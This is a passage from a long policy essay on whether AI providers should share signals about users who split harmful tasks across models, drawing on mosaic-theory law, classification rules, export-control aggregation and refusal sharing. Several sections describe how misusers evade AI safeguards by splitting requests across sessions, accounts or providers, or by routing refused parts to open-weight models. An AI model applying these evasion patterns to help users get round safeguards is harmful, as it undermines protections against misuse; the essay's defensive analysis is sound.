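Another case comes closer to what cross-provider sharing is meant to prevent. A platform gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries that Anthropic does not serve, and it sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May and told the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic does not say that the scientists intended harm. The operator was looking for a more permissive model rather than hiding a project by splitting it into harmless parts. A warning to the competitor would have helped only if the competitor also wanted to refuse those requests.

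A tip did work in a smaller case, when OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service. Anthropic then found an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics in batches of fifty. It judged that the posts had not reached or influenced any real people.

Several people in the same reports spread their work within one company's service. OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts that each seemed to handle a different technical job, some of it related to malware. Someone in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news, and probably used other companies' models to illustrate it. A buyer used Claude to obtain goods for Russian government and defence customers, and Anthropic said the individual requests, such as supplier searches and price quotes, looked mundane. This case is closer to a split task than the dating apps are, and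 Anthropic uncovered it from its own records.

Evidence of splitting within ordinary use of a model also comes from outside the AI companies. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study of criminals' prompt logs, found that splitting risky work across sessions and files was an effective way to get past safeguards.

Nobody appears to have published the share of misuse cases that involve several providers. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025 but gave examples rather than a count of such cases, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says only that such activity is "not always limited to one AI model". In a June 2026 analysis, Anthropic classified 13,873 observations of malicious activity, which came from 832 accounts according to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon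 de Reya. The firm points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and that sophisticated users may deliberately go elsewhere.

Counting published cases is a poor way to estimate the share of operations that use several providers. Anthropic selects notable and novel cases, which probably favours operations that combine several models, but a company usually learns about a customer's other AI services only if the customer mentions them or someone else passes on a tip, so it will miss many. A better count would start with a random sample of accounts banned for serious misuse and ask other providers to look for the same people. Even that would miss people whose requests never aroused suspicion, and most people who split a task are probably in that group.

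### The open-weight alternative

Open-weight models limit what even perfect sharing could achieve, and they are catching up with commercial ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they were 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI compared each open-weight model with closed models of similar performance and counted the months between their releases.

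The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

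Cost is not a major obstacle. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is less capable. Safeguards in the open-weight models barely hindered AISI's tests.

If that lag holds, a successful exchange of warnings would delay a would-be hacker by about half a year. Defenders could use that time to repair their systems, but afterward the hacker would no longer need a commercial provider. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump made in April by the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The estimate also covers only hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to put the gap for AI in general at four to eight months, but a general average is a weak guide to the gap in dangerous biology.

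Sharing information about distillation might lengthen the delay. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models used to lead foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. If companies could slow distillation, whatever they prevented on their own services would take longer to become possible elsewhere. Working together against distillation could therefore make it more worthwhile to work together against split tasks.

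Any such delay ends when a developer releases an open-weight model with the same abilities. AISI points out that the developer cannot then withdraw the model or control who uses it.

Many criminals still use commercial services. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* describes the models in the Talos logs as mostly closed, but the researchers were studying computers that ran commercial tools such as Claude Code and Codex, so the logs can't show what criminals in general prefer. Brown and colleagues note that even someone with a copy of a provider's model could benefit from the provider's faster hardware, or from the software tools and private data connected to its service.

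A person can use a commercial model and an open-weight model together. In the experiments by Brown and by Jones and their colleagues, the open-weight model handled the parts that a commercial model would have refused. Those requests never reached a company, so providers could not have found them by exchanging signals.

### A trial that could measure the difference

A randomised trial could measure how much using several providers helps. Researchers would give volunteers a difficult but harmless project, and the participating providers would agree to treat part of the necessary knowledge as forbidden. One group would work without AI and a second with only an open-weight model. A third would have the open-weight model and one account with one provider, a fourth would have the model and several accounts with that provider, and a fifth would have the model and accounts with several providers.

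Every group with commercial access would need the same total number of requests, because otherwise the people with several providers might do better simply by asking more questions. The providers would run the history-based monitoring they use on real customers, and experts who did not know each volunteer's group would judge the finished work.

The most useful comparison would be between people with several accounts at one provider and people with accounts at several providers. If both groups did equally well, sharing signals between companies would offer little until each company could link accounts on its own service. If the group using several providers did much better, a sixth group could use the same providers while those companies shared signals. Its results would show how much of the possible benefit sharing delivers, and the researchers could include innocent users to count false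 alarms.

The trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 30 to 40 per cent, at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a rise from 30 to 32 per cent would take more than 8,000 per group. Researchers could begin more cheaply by having AI models play the users, as Brown and colleagues did, and recruit people only if the first results suggested a difference large enough for a trial to detect.

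## What the debate over classifying combinations of unclassified facts shows

Before anybody could run such a trial, or look for split tasks among real customers, they would have to decide which combinations of harmless answers count as dangerous. American officials and judges have argued over a similar question for more than fifty years, because the government sometimes wants to withhold harmless facts on the ground that an enemy could combine them. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the idea uncontroversial as a statement of fact. But lawyers usually offer it as an argument for keeping a document secret or closing a hearing, and then a judge has to decide whether these particular facts are dangerous together. (Search law has its own mosaic theory, about police surveillance.)

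### How the theory entered secrecy law

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 and wanted to write about it. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court held that his secrecy agreement obliged him to let the agency review his writing before publication and remove classified material that was not already public. The court did not want judges to check whether the agency had classified each item correctly. It reasoned that the importance of one item often depends on many others, so a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to someone with a broader view. This reasoning therefore concerned both the danger and who is competent to judge it.

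The image of a mosaic comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), in which the appeals court in Washington compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic out of thousands of innocuous pieces. Opponents of the Vietnam War had sued over the National Security Agency's interception of their messages, and the government refused to say whether it had intercepted any particular person's. The court accepted the refusal because a foreign intelligence service that knew whose messages the agency had read could work out which channels it monitored. Without knowing whose messages the agency had intercepted, the protesters could not pursue their claims.

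The Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two people had requested government records under the Freedom of Information Act to find out who had carried out the CIA's research on controlling human behaviour. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names. It also let the agency withhold the names of some of their universities, because a reader might use them to identify the researchers. Although the agency had already named many of the institutions, it did not have to name the rest.

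### A written test

A president's executive order sets most of the rules for classifying information. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order allowed an official to classify a fact if its release could cause damage "in the context of other information", which covers a great many facts. Bill Clinton's 1995 order contained a narrower test for collections of facts, and Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) kept it as section 1.7(e). *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, published in August 2026, cites Obama's order as the source of the current rules. It was written by the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification. No replacement for the order appears to have followed.

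Section 1.7(e) covers "compilations of items of information that are individually unclassified". NASA's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), adds that the items must already exist. An official may classify the collection if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets two further conditions.

The added relationship must meet the ordinary standards for classification. The government must own, produce or control the information, and it must fall into a listed category such as military plans or weapons of mass destruction. An authorised official must reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe that damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, the official must leave it unclassified.

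The other condition is that the individual items do not already reveal the relationship. If one of them does, the collection has added nothing.

Suppose a naval base has three unclassified records: an order for cold-weather clothing, a notice cancelling a ship's leave from 3 March, and a request to finish the crew's dental checks before that date. Together they suggest that the ship will sail somewhere cold in early March. An official could classify the three records as a set and leave each one unclassified, because the sailing is a military operation, the official can describe how an enemy might use the date, and none of the records mentions the sailing. But if the clothing order gave the destination and date, the official would have to consider classifying that order instead of the set.

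A complete telephone directory of the base is a harder case. An enemy could build one from separate office lists, so the directory saves a lot of work without necessarily revealing anything new. Specialists in classification have disagreed about when a collection of unclassified facts deserves protection, and section 1.7(e) does not mention saved effort. This would be a serious omission for AI, because a model might spare somebody months of reading without giving them any fact that a good library lacks. Under a test copied from the order, that would not count as a danger.

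### Courts after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government detained more than 700 people on immigration charges and 134 on federal criminal charges. It also held an undisclosed number as material witnesses, whose testimony it wanted to secure. Civil-liberties groups requested the detainees' names under the Freedom of Information Act. The government had not classified the names, so it relied on an exemption for law-enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to interfere" with an investigation.

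The trial judge, Gladys Kessler, ordered the government to release the names. She thought the mosaic theory applied only to classified information, and that the law-enforcement exemption required officials to assess each disclosure individually. The appeals court reversed her by two votes to one. Sentelle (2003) wrote for the majority in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* that a complete list would give terrorist groups a "composite picture" of the investigation, including which of their members it had missed. Quoting *Sims*, he held that courts owe officials deference whenever disclosure might harm national security, whichever exemption the officials use.

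That let the government use the theory for unclassified records. It only had to predict interference credibly, and did not have to show that the list met section 1.7(e).

The names, however, formed an unusually well-defined combination. Sentelle pointed out that the groups had asked for the names of everyone detained in the investigation, not for "bits and pieces." A provider looking for a split task would have to find the pieces among unrelated requests before it could consider what they accomplish together.

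Two other appeals courts disagreed about closing deportation hearings. The chief immigration judge, Michael Creppy, had closed every hearing in "special interest" cases, which involved people the attorney general thought might know something about the attacks. News organisations argued that the First Amendment gave them a right to attend.

In *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, decided in October 2002, the newspapers lost two to one, according to ACLU-NJ, which had brought their case. Chief Judge Becker acknowledged that the government's account of the danger was "to some degree speculative", but his court would not "lightly second-guess" security concerns that seemed credible. The closure achieved little, according to The Nation's *Letter From Newark*, by a reporter shut out of one of the hearings. The detainee's lawyer came out and recounted the whole hearing, as the law allowed, and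 other detainees had listened while waiting their turn.

Two months earlier the Sixth Circuit had ruled the other way in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, warning that "Democracies die behind closed doors" (quoted in a comparison of the two rulings by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2002). The judges deferred to the government's experts on the point that terrorists could piece information together. But they held that the government had to justify closing each hearing with specific findings, and the immigration judge had made none. They also worried that the government's argument could justify closing any hearing. The government had suggested that even omissions were dangerous, because a terrorist who heard no mention of a planned attack could infer that investigators did not know about it.

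The Supreme Court declined to hear either the New Jersey case or the one about the names, so the disagreement remained. The courts had much the same evidence about what terrorists could infer, but they differed over whether a plausible argument about a whole category could excuse the government from examining each case in it.

### Pozen's objection and the government's answer

The Yale Law Journal published David Pozen's study of the theory in December 2005, when he was a law student. Just Security later noted that the government was by then using the theory more often to resist requests for records. Pozen thought the theory was essentially valid but objected to how agencies and courts applied it.

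In the WNYC Studios interview *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen explained that a mosaic claim is almost impossible to rebut. The government says that an unknown adversary might combine the information with something else in a way the government cannot specify, and the person requesting the records cannot prove otherwise. The argument also has no natural stopping point, since nearly any fact can become dangerous alongside some other fact. Pozen worried that this would tempt agencies to make mosaic claims when their ordinary reasons for secrecy were weak.

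Pozen knew of only one Freedom of Information case in which the government had used the mosaic theory and lost. A reporter named Gerstein had asked for statistics on how often the FBI used search warrants without immediately telling the targets. The government said that criminals could adapt if they knew the pattern. The court did its own analysis, found the claim too weak and ordered the release. Pozen wanted other judges to review such claims themselves too, while still deferring to plausible ones. He acknowledged that the government wins most national-security lawsuits, so its record in mosaic cases does not establish that judges are especially credulous about the theory.

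The government had already answered similar objections in the detainee case. In its brief opposing Supreme Court review, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) compared the request to a crime boss asking the police for a list of everyone they had interviewed. Such a list would reveal where the investigation was heading and where the police had not looked. The department argued that the law requires only that interference be reasonably likely, and that counterterrorism officials can predict what terrorists will do better than judges can. It also argued that nobody could sort the important names from the unimportant ones, because a detainee's significance might change as the investigation developed.

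The comparison with the crime boss is the best part of this reply because it identifies the larger picture that the names would reveal. A critic can dispute it, as Kessler did when she reasoned that terrorist groups probably already knew which of their members were in custody. The argument about changing significance is much worse because it would justify withholding any fact indefinitely, which was Pozen's complaint. Yet judges still accept mosaic claims. In a 2020 ruling, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2020), a court let the FBI withhold records that it had reviewed "with an eye toward the so-called 'mosaic' effect".

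Some mosaic claims could be tested. Williams, a senior federal appeals judge, recalls that the FBI's director wrote about a test called "Operation Mosaic" in a 1982 article on seemingly innocuous records released under the Act. An agency could give the records to analysts who do not know the secret and see whether they work it out. This is close to the measure that Glukhov and colleagues proposed for AI, which compares what a user believes before and after receiving a set of answers. Such a test cannot rule out an adversary who has information the analysts lack, but it could produce evidence against the agency's claim.

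### Combinations as evidence against a person

The theory has uses beyond withholding records. *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation* (2012) describes its use in lawsuits over state secrets and in challenges by men whom the United States held as terrorism suspects. In the detention cases, the government argued that many weak pieces of evidence together proved a prisoner's links to al-Qaeda.

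Kessler heard some of these cases too. In 2009 she ruled for a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, warning that a mosaic is only as persuasive as its tiles and the glue that holds them together. The next year the appeals court reversed her in another prisoner's case, *Al-Adahi v. Obama*, partly because she had judged each piece of evidence in isolation, although several weak pieces can together make a strong case.

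Both points are right, and which matters more depends on whether the pieces are independent. Suppose a user makes five requests, each three times as common among people with a harmful plan as among everyone else. If the requests are independent, together they multiply the odds of a harmful plan by 243. But if all five belong to the same chemistry course, they may be little more informative than one, and the odds may only triple. A monitoring system that treated them as independent would flag everyone taking the course.

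AI companies would use combinations in both of these ways, as a reason to withhold an answer and as evidence about the person asking. The second use needs better evidence because a mistake can do more harm to one person. When an agency withholds a record under the Freedom of Information Act, nobody can read it, and the loss to any one reader is usually small. An AI user who is wrongly suspected may lose an account or receive a visit from the police.

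### The Progressive case

In 1979 the U.S. government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, said he had assembled the article using only unclassified material and interviews. He wanted to show that secrecy was preventing public debate about nuclear weapons.

Executive orders on classification cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The government said that parts of Morland's article were not public. It also argued that even public facts could become secret once a writer had collected and synthesised them.

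In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop the weapon sooner. He considered it less terrible to ban the article by mistake than to allow it by mistake.

The ban failed anyway. While the magazine was appealing, a researcher found a report with sensitive information on the open shelves of a government laboratory's library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, put similar material in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The government abandoned the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

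The lawsuit also showed every reader that Morland had got close to something real. A provider that suddenly refuses a question or bans a user can likewise reveal that one of the pieces mattered.

The case shows that an injunction against one publisher is a weak defence when other people can assemble the same pieces. A single AI provider's refusal is weak for the same reason if its rivals will answer the same questions. The case does not show that trying to control a combination is always pointless. The lawsuit itself drew Hansen and others to the subject, and without it the material might have stayed scattered for years. Nor does the government's decision to drop the case show whether publication did any harm.

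### What carries over to AI requests

A government official can classify a set of harmless records because the official knows the secret they would reveal together. A clerk who orders cold-weather clothing may not know that a ship is leaving. Most employees of an AI company, like the clerk, don't know what harmless requests could produce together, and even the company's biologists can recognise only the dangerous combinations they already know about.

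The classification system deals with this by having a few people decide what to classify and many people apply their decisions. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, officials made 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, and 49 million "derivative" ones, which carry an earlier decision into new documents. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. AI companies could similarly have a few weapons specialists define the dangerous combinations and use automated systems to look for them. The specialists could do this work at Hersman's proposed centre.

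The same figures are also a reason for caution, because one bad decision can spread through hundreds of documents. The institute adds that, because agencies lack objective standards, the CIA may insist on keeping a document secret after the State Department has agreed to declassify it. The oversight office stopped publishing the totals because the agencies' data were so poor. If trained officials with a written order struggle this much, rival companies that exchange vague warnings about suspicious patterns will probably do worse.

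An agency can at least review all its own records together to see what they reveal, and withhold the last piece if the others have already been released. An AI provider sees only its own answers, so it cannot tell whether its next one would complete a dangerous combination begun with another provider's answers. Neither a public list of dangerous combinations nor better judgement about individual questions would solve this.

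### What a usable test would have to state

Section 1.7(e) is still a better model than the looser standard in the detainee case, because an official who uses it has to name what the combined facts reveal that the separate facts do not. A comparable test for AI requests would begin by describing a dangerous result, such as a particular ability to cause mass casualties, narrowly enough for an expert to judge whether a set of answers provides it. "Biological misuse" would be too broad, because nearly every biology student's questions have some connection to it.

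The test would then specify what the answers provide together that none of them provides alone. It would also need to compare that with what the person could find in textbooks, through a search engine or from an open-weight model, a comparison the executive order lacks. If saved effort counts as a danger, the test has to set a threshold high enough that saving an afternoon in the library does not make anyone a suspect.

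A rule for judging AI requests in combination would need to limit which requests a company may combine. The papers in a government file are already together, but AI requests may come from different accounts, companies and years. The rule would have to specify how far apart two requests can be and how sure the company must be that the same person sent them. Without those limits, anyone who asks questions for long enough will eventually have requested all the pieces of something harmful, and Pozen's objection applies in full.

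The test should also identify what would clear a person, such as a confirmed job at a laboratory that does this work. Before any company uses the test on customers, reviewers should try to separate planted harmful projects from the histories of ordinary students and researchers without being told which are which. If they can't, the company should not use the test. Even if the trial succeeds, the company's response to a user should depend on how confident it is. A modest suspicion might justify asking for identification, while a ban or a report to the police should require much more confidence.

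Finally, it needs an expiry date and a way to appeal. The executive order gives most classified information a release date, often after ten years. AI would need much shorter periods, because open-weight models have been catching up within months. Appeals would also have to be quick, because a researcher who loses access to a model in the middle of a project may have to abandon the work. ISOO reports that the government's appeals panel for classification has more than 1,200 cases waiting, over half of them because an agency missed a deadline.

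The companies could publish their rules for combining requests, clearing users and hearing appeals, even if they could not publish their descriptions of dangerous results. Similarly, anyone can read section 1.7(e), although many of the guides that apply it to particular secrets are not public. An independent panel with security clearances could check the secret descriptions against the companies' published rules.

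## How export controls and cash rules add up small transactions

Trade and banking regulators often use an *aggregation rule*, which adds several small transactions together and treats them as one. This is more mechanical than classifying combined facts, which requires officials to judge what the combination reveals. The United States has aggregation rules for exports and for cash, and governments also warn one another about buyers they have turned down. Smugglers and money launderers have had decades to look for ways around these rules, so there is some evidence of where they fail.

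### Small shipments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. Some of these goods need a licence to be exported to certain countries, but BIS exempts small orders of many classes of goods. Each of these classes has a dollar limit, and an exporter may send an order to a long list of countries without a licence if the goods of each class in it are worth no more than the limit for that class.

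BIS forbids anyone to divide an order that exceeds the dollar limit or to present it as several orders. For example, if the limit is $5,000, a seller may not send a $12,000 order as three parcels worth $4,000 each. Buyers and sellers also may not adjust their orders to fit the limit. An order that was already within the limit may be shipped in several parcels, because dividing it doesn't evade the limit.

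Genuine small orders could still add up to a large one, so BIS also sets a yearly cap. In one calendar year, a recipient may receive goods of one class worth up to twelve times the limit. With a $5,000 limit, the cap is $60,000. A laboratory that orders $4,000 of these goods every month receives $48,000, which is within the cap. If it orders that much every three weeks, the fifteenth order reaches the cap, and the exporter cannot use the exemption for the sixteenth. Sending the goods through several middlemen does not restart the count, because BIS adds up everything that goes to the same final recipient.

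However, the rule adds up values only within each class. In BIS's example, an $8,000 order qualifies under two $5,000 limits because it contains $3,500 of one class and $4,500 of another. Somebody collecting different parts for one dangerous machine could keep every class under its limit. A split AI task is usually like that collection of parts, since it consists of different questions rather than one question asked many times.

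An exporter also knows only its own sales. If the laboratory buys the same goods from a second exporter, neither company can tell from its own books that the laboratory's total purchases have passed $60,000.

### American parts in foreign products

A foreign manufacturer can build American components into a product and sell it to a country that could not have bought the components directly. BIS therefore applies its rules to the whole product if controlled American components make up more than a set share of its value. According to BIS's *Part 734*, the usual threshold is 25 per cent, but 10 per cent for a few countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea. A component counts towards the threshold only if it would need a licence to be shipped to the destination by itself.

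Suppose a German company sells a machine for $200,000 that contains twelve American components worth $3,000 each, all of which would need a licence for export to either Brazil or Iran. Each component is 1.5 per cent of the machine's price, but together they cost $36,000, or 18 per cent. The American rules apply if the company sells the machine to Iran, but not if it sells it to Brazil.

For some items, BIS exempts no amount of American content, however small. For example, foreign encryption technology that incorporates any controlled American encryption technology is subject to American export rules.

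This rule can cover combinations because the manufacturer calculates the percentage. The manufacturer knows every component, must keep a record of the calculation, and has premises that an inspector can visit. When a user splits a task among AI providers, the user is in the manufacturer's position, and the providers are like component suppliers who never see the machine.

### Public facts and private help

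BIS does not control *published* information, meaning information that the public can get and pass on without restriction. Information from libraries, open conferences and public websites counts as published. The few exceptions include computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. A provider that repeats a published textbook to a foreign user seems to have exported nothing that BIS controls.

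Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that this exclusion protects AI companies less than it appears to. A model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published, and a private answer to one user is not a publication. The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote the article, asked models from four American developers plain questions about several kinds of military equipment. It assessed the answers with an expert who used to do such work for the State Department, and found that every model gave information on at least one kind that would probably fall under arms controls. Nobody tested the answers by building anything.

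The article's argument about scattered facts applies the mosaic theory to exports. If regulators accepted it, a model's answer could need an export licence even if every sentence in it came from a public website. But the article describes one model combining the facts. If a user instead collects them from three companies and combines them at home, none of the companies has produced the new information.

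The State Department's rules for military goods, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), come closer to addressing the problem. They control *technical data* about weapons, but that category excludes information in the public domain (official text on eCFR) and the general science that schools and universities teach (2020 edition on GovInfo). They separately control *defense services*, which include helping a foreign person design, make, repair or use a weapon. An American who provides such a service under an agreement needs approval even if "all the information relied upon" is public (regulation reproduced by Lexaris).

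Helping a foreign person with a weapon can be a controlled service even when every fact used is public. For example, a retired engineer might use only library books to advise a foreign army on improving a missile. The army could have borrowed the same books, but it would not have known which pages mattered or how to apply them, and the engineer needs approval to provide that help.

Unlike the engineer, a provider that receives one question about metal fatigue does not know about the missile. It is also unsettled whether an AI company performs a defense service when its model answers a stranger. The ITAR approach fits a customer who describes the whole project to one provider much better than one who never describes it.

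### What an exporter has to know

If goods always need a licence for a particular country, an exporter that ships them there without one can face a civil penalty even for an innocent mistake. Criminal punishment requires a wilful violation. According to Just Security, the same strict civil standard could apply to an AI company whose model was tricked by a user.

For more ordinary goods, whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on what it knows. A company can ship common laboratory glassware to most countries without a licence, but it needs one if it knows the buyer will use the glassware to make chemical or biological weapons. BIS also controls some of the help that Americans give such weapons programmes anywhere in the world, even when they ship nothing.

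Under the export regulations, an exporter "knows" something if the exporter is aware of a high probability that it is true. Officials can infer that awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance lists *red flags*, or warning signs. The buyer may be reluctant to say what the product is for, or may turn down the installation and training that normally come with it. The product may not suit the buyer's business, as when a small bakery orders sophisticated computers. An exporter can generally believe what the customer says unless there is a red flag. In that case, the exporter has to look into it, and should not complete the sale until it has an innocent explanation or has asked BIS. Exporters also may not protect themselves by discouraging customers from giving them information.

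A carefully split task might raise no red flags. The guidance would be more useful to a provider that looks at a whole account and notices, for example, that an advertising agency has begun to ask about growing cells. The agency might be starting a campaign for a biotechnology company, and because odd requests can have innocent explanations like this, BIS expects exporters to ask before they refuse.

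The rule against deliberate ignorance is harder to apply to AI companies. A prosecutor might compare a provider that sells a no-storage service to an exporter who prefers not to know. That seems unfair when the customer is a hospital or law firm that wants its records kept private, but a provider that stopped storing records because it feared what it would find would be harder to defend. Regulators would have to say which records a provider should keep before they could fairly blame it for not having them.

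### Telling other governments about a refusal

During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq made chemical weapons with materials bought through ordinary trade from several countries. Those countries controlled different chemicals, so a buyer refused by one country could try another. In 1985 some governments began meeting as the Australia Group to align their controls on chemical and, later, biological materials.

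Members of the group also tell one another when they refuse a licence. If another member then receives an application to sell the same or a similar item to the same recipient, it agrees to consult the government that refused before approving the sale. Diplomats call this a *no-undercut* policy. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar arrangement for civilian goods useful in a nuclear programme, under which a refusal remains in effect for three years.

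These are political commitments between governments, but the European Union has made the practice a legal duty in Regulation 2021/821. Before a member state grants a licence, its officials must check other member states' recorded refusals. If one seems to match, they must consult the country that refused, which has ten working days to say whether it considers the transactions essentially identical. If it does not answer, the officials may assume that it does not consider them essentially identical. They can still grant the licence after the consultation, but must then explain their reasons to the other member states and the European Commission. Each country must review its refusals within three years and renew, change or withdraw them.

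Suppose Dutch officials refuse a licence for a fermentation tank because they doubt the buyer's story, and the buyer then orders a similar tank from an Italian company. The Italian officials find the Dutch refusal and ask the Dutch about it. They may learn that the buyer's laboratory was a rented mailbox, which they could not have learned from the Italian application.

This is the closest legal precedent for cross-provider sharing. The countries compete for the same sales, as AI companies do, and a country that refused alone would lose business. Consultation means it loses less, because a rival cannot quietly take the order. Each country still makes its own decision, so one country's mistake does not automatically bind the rest.

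Governments can share export licence refusals only after one of them has refused an application, and each application names the item, the recipient and usually the intended use. A person who splits a task among AI providers may get an answer to every question, which leaves no refusals to share. Some parts may go unanswered, as they did in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, but providers also refuse many innocent requests, and a shared record of every refusal would mostly contain such requests from biologists and security engineers.

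The Australia Group's policy also leaves out refusals under *catch-all* controls, which governments use to stop sales of unlisted goods when they suspect a connection with weapons. These goods are harmless apart from the buyer's intended use, which makes them the closest trade equivalent of a harmless question in a split task. Even governments that have cooperated for forty years have found it easier to share refusals about listed goods than unlisted ones.

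### Two deposits of $9,000

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A bank must add up cash deposits made on the same business day if it knows they are by or for the same person. If a restaurant owner deposits $9,000 at one branch in the morning and $9,000 at another branch of the same bank in the afternoon, the total is $18,000, so the bank files a report.

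If the owner takes the second $9,000 to a different bank, each bank records $9,000 and neither has to file that report. The Treasury's database can't connect the deposits, because neither has been reported. A bank must still file a suspicion report if it suspects that the customer is avoiding the limit, but the Treasury told banks in October 2025 that an amount close to $10,000 does not by itself require one. The law allows, but does not require, banks to share suspicions of money laundering with one another.

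Congress addressed the gap in 1986 by making it a crime to *structure* cash transactions, which includes splitting them at one bank or several to evade the reporting requirement. The restaurant owner commits this offence by using two banks to avoid a report, even if every dollar came from selling dinners. It is not an offence to use two banks because the restaurant has a loan with one and pays its staff from the other. The bank records could be identical in both cases, so prosecutors have to prove the purpose from other evidence.

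Sometimes that evidence is plentiful. In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and wanted to pay part of it in cash without anyone filing a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1994 because the government had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. Prosecutors must still prove that the person knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it.

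Enforcement has also hurt people whose money was legal. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported on a sample of structuring cases in which the tax authority had seized property, and in about nine out of ten the money had come from a legal source. Repeated deposits just under $10,000 were reasonable evidence that someone was avoiding a form, but poor evidence of any other crime. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

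### Front companies and smuggled chips

AI chips are a recent test of export controls against well-funded buyers. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful chips to China, and smugglers get them there through companies in other countries. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two estimates use different units and cover different periods, so they do not show how fast smuggling grew. Both ranges are wide, as one would expect for a hidden trade.

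In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to a US server maker with conspiring to divert its machines to China. According to the prosecutors, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and passed many of them on. They allege that the conspirators set out dummy servers for inspectors.

Front companies defeat most of the rules described so far. Refusal sharing compares the recipient's name with earlier refusals, and a new company has none. The yearly cap on small shipments starts again from zero if officials do not recognise the new company as an earlier recipient. Red flags help more, because a company with no history that wants a great many servers is suspicious, but a seller who is in on the scheme will ignore them.

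The estimates show that a determined buyer can obtain controlled goods in quantity. The controls may still have limited sales, since smuggling takes time and costs money, and nobody knows exactly how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Chips are also in some ways easy to control, because a server is heavy, has a serial number, and should be in the building where the buyer said it would be. An answer from an AI model has none of these properties, and opening an account with a provider is much cheaper than setting up a company in Malaysia.

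### What the June 2026 order controlled

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, applied export controls to AI models themselves. He ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, having decided there were "appropriate safeguards" for "certain trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. He lifted the controls on both models four days later.

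The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China. Those letters help when the government has learned something about a buyer that the seller could not have found out, because a seller that has received one cannot plead ignorance. The letter to Anthropic named no buyer. Lutnick wrote that he feared use by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, but the restriction also covered Canadians and Danes.

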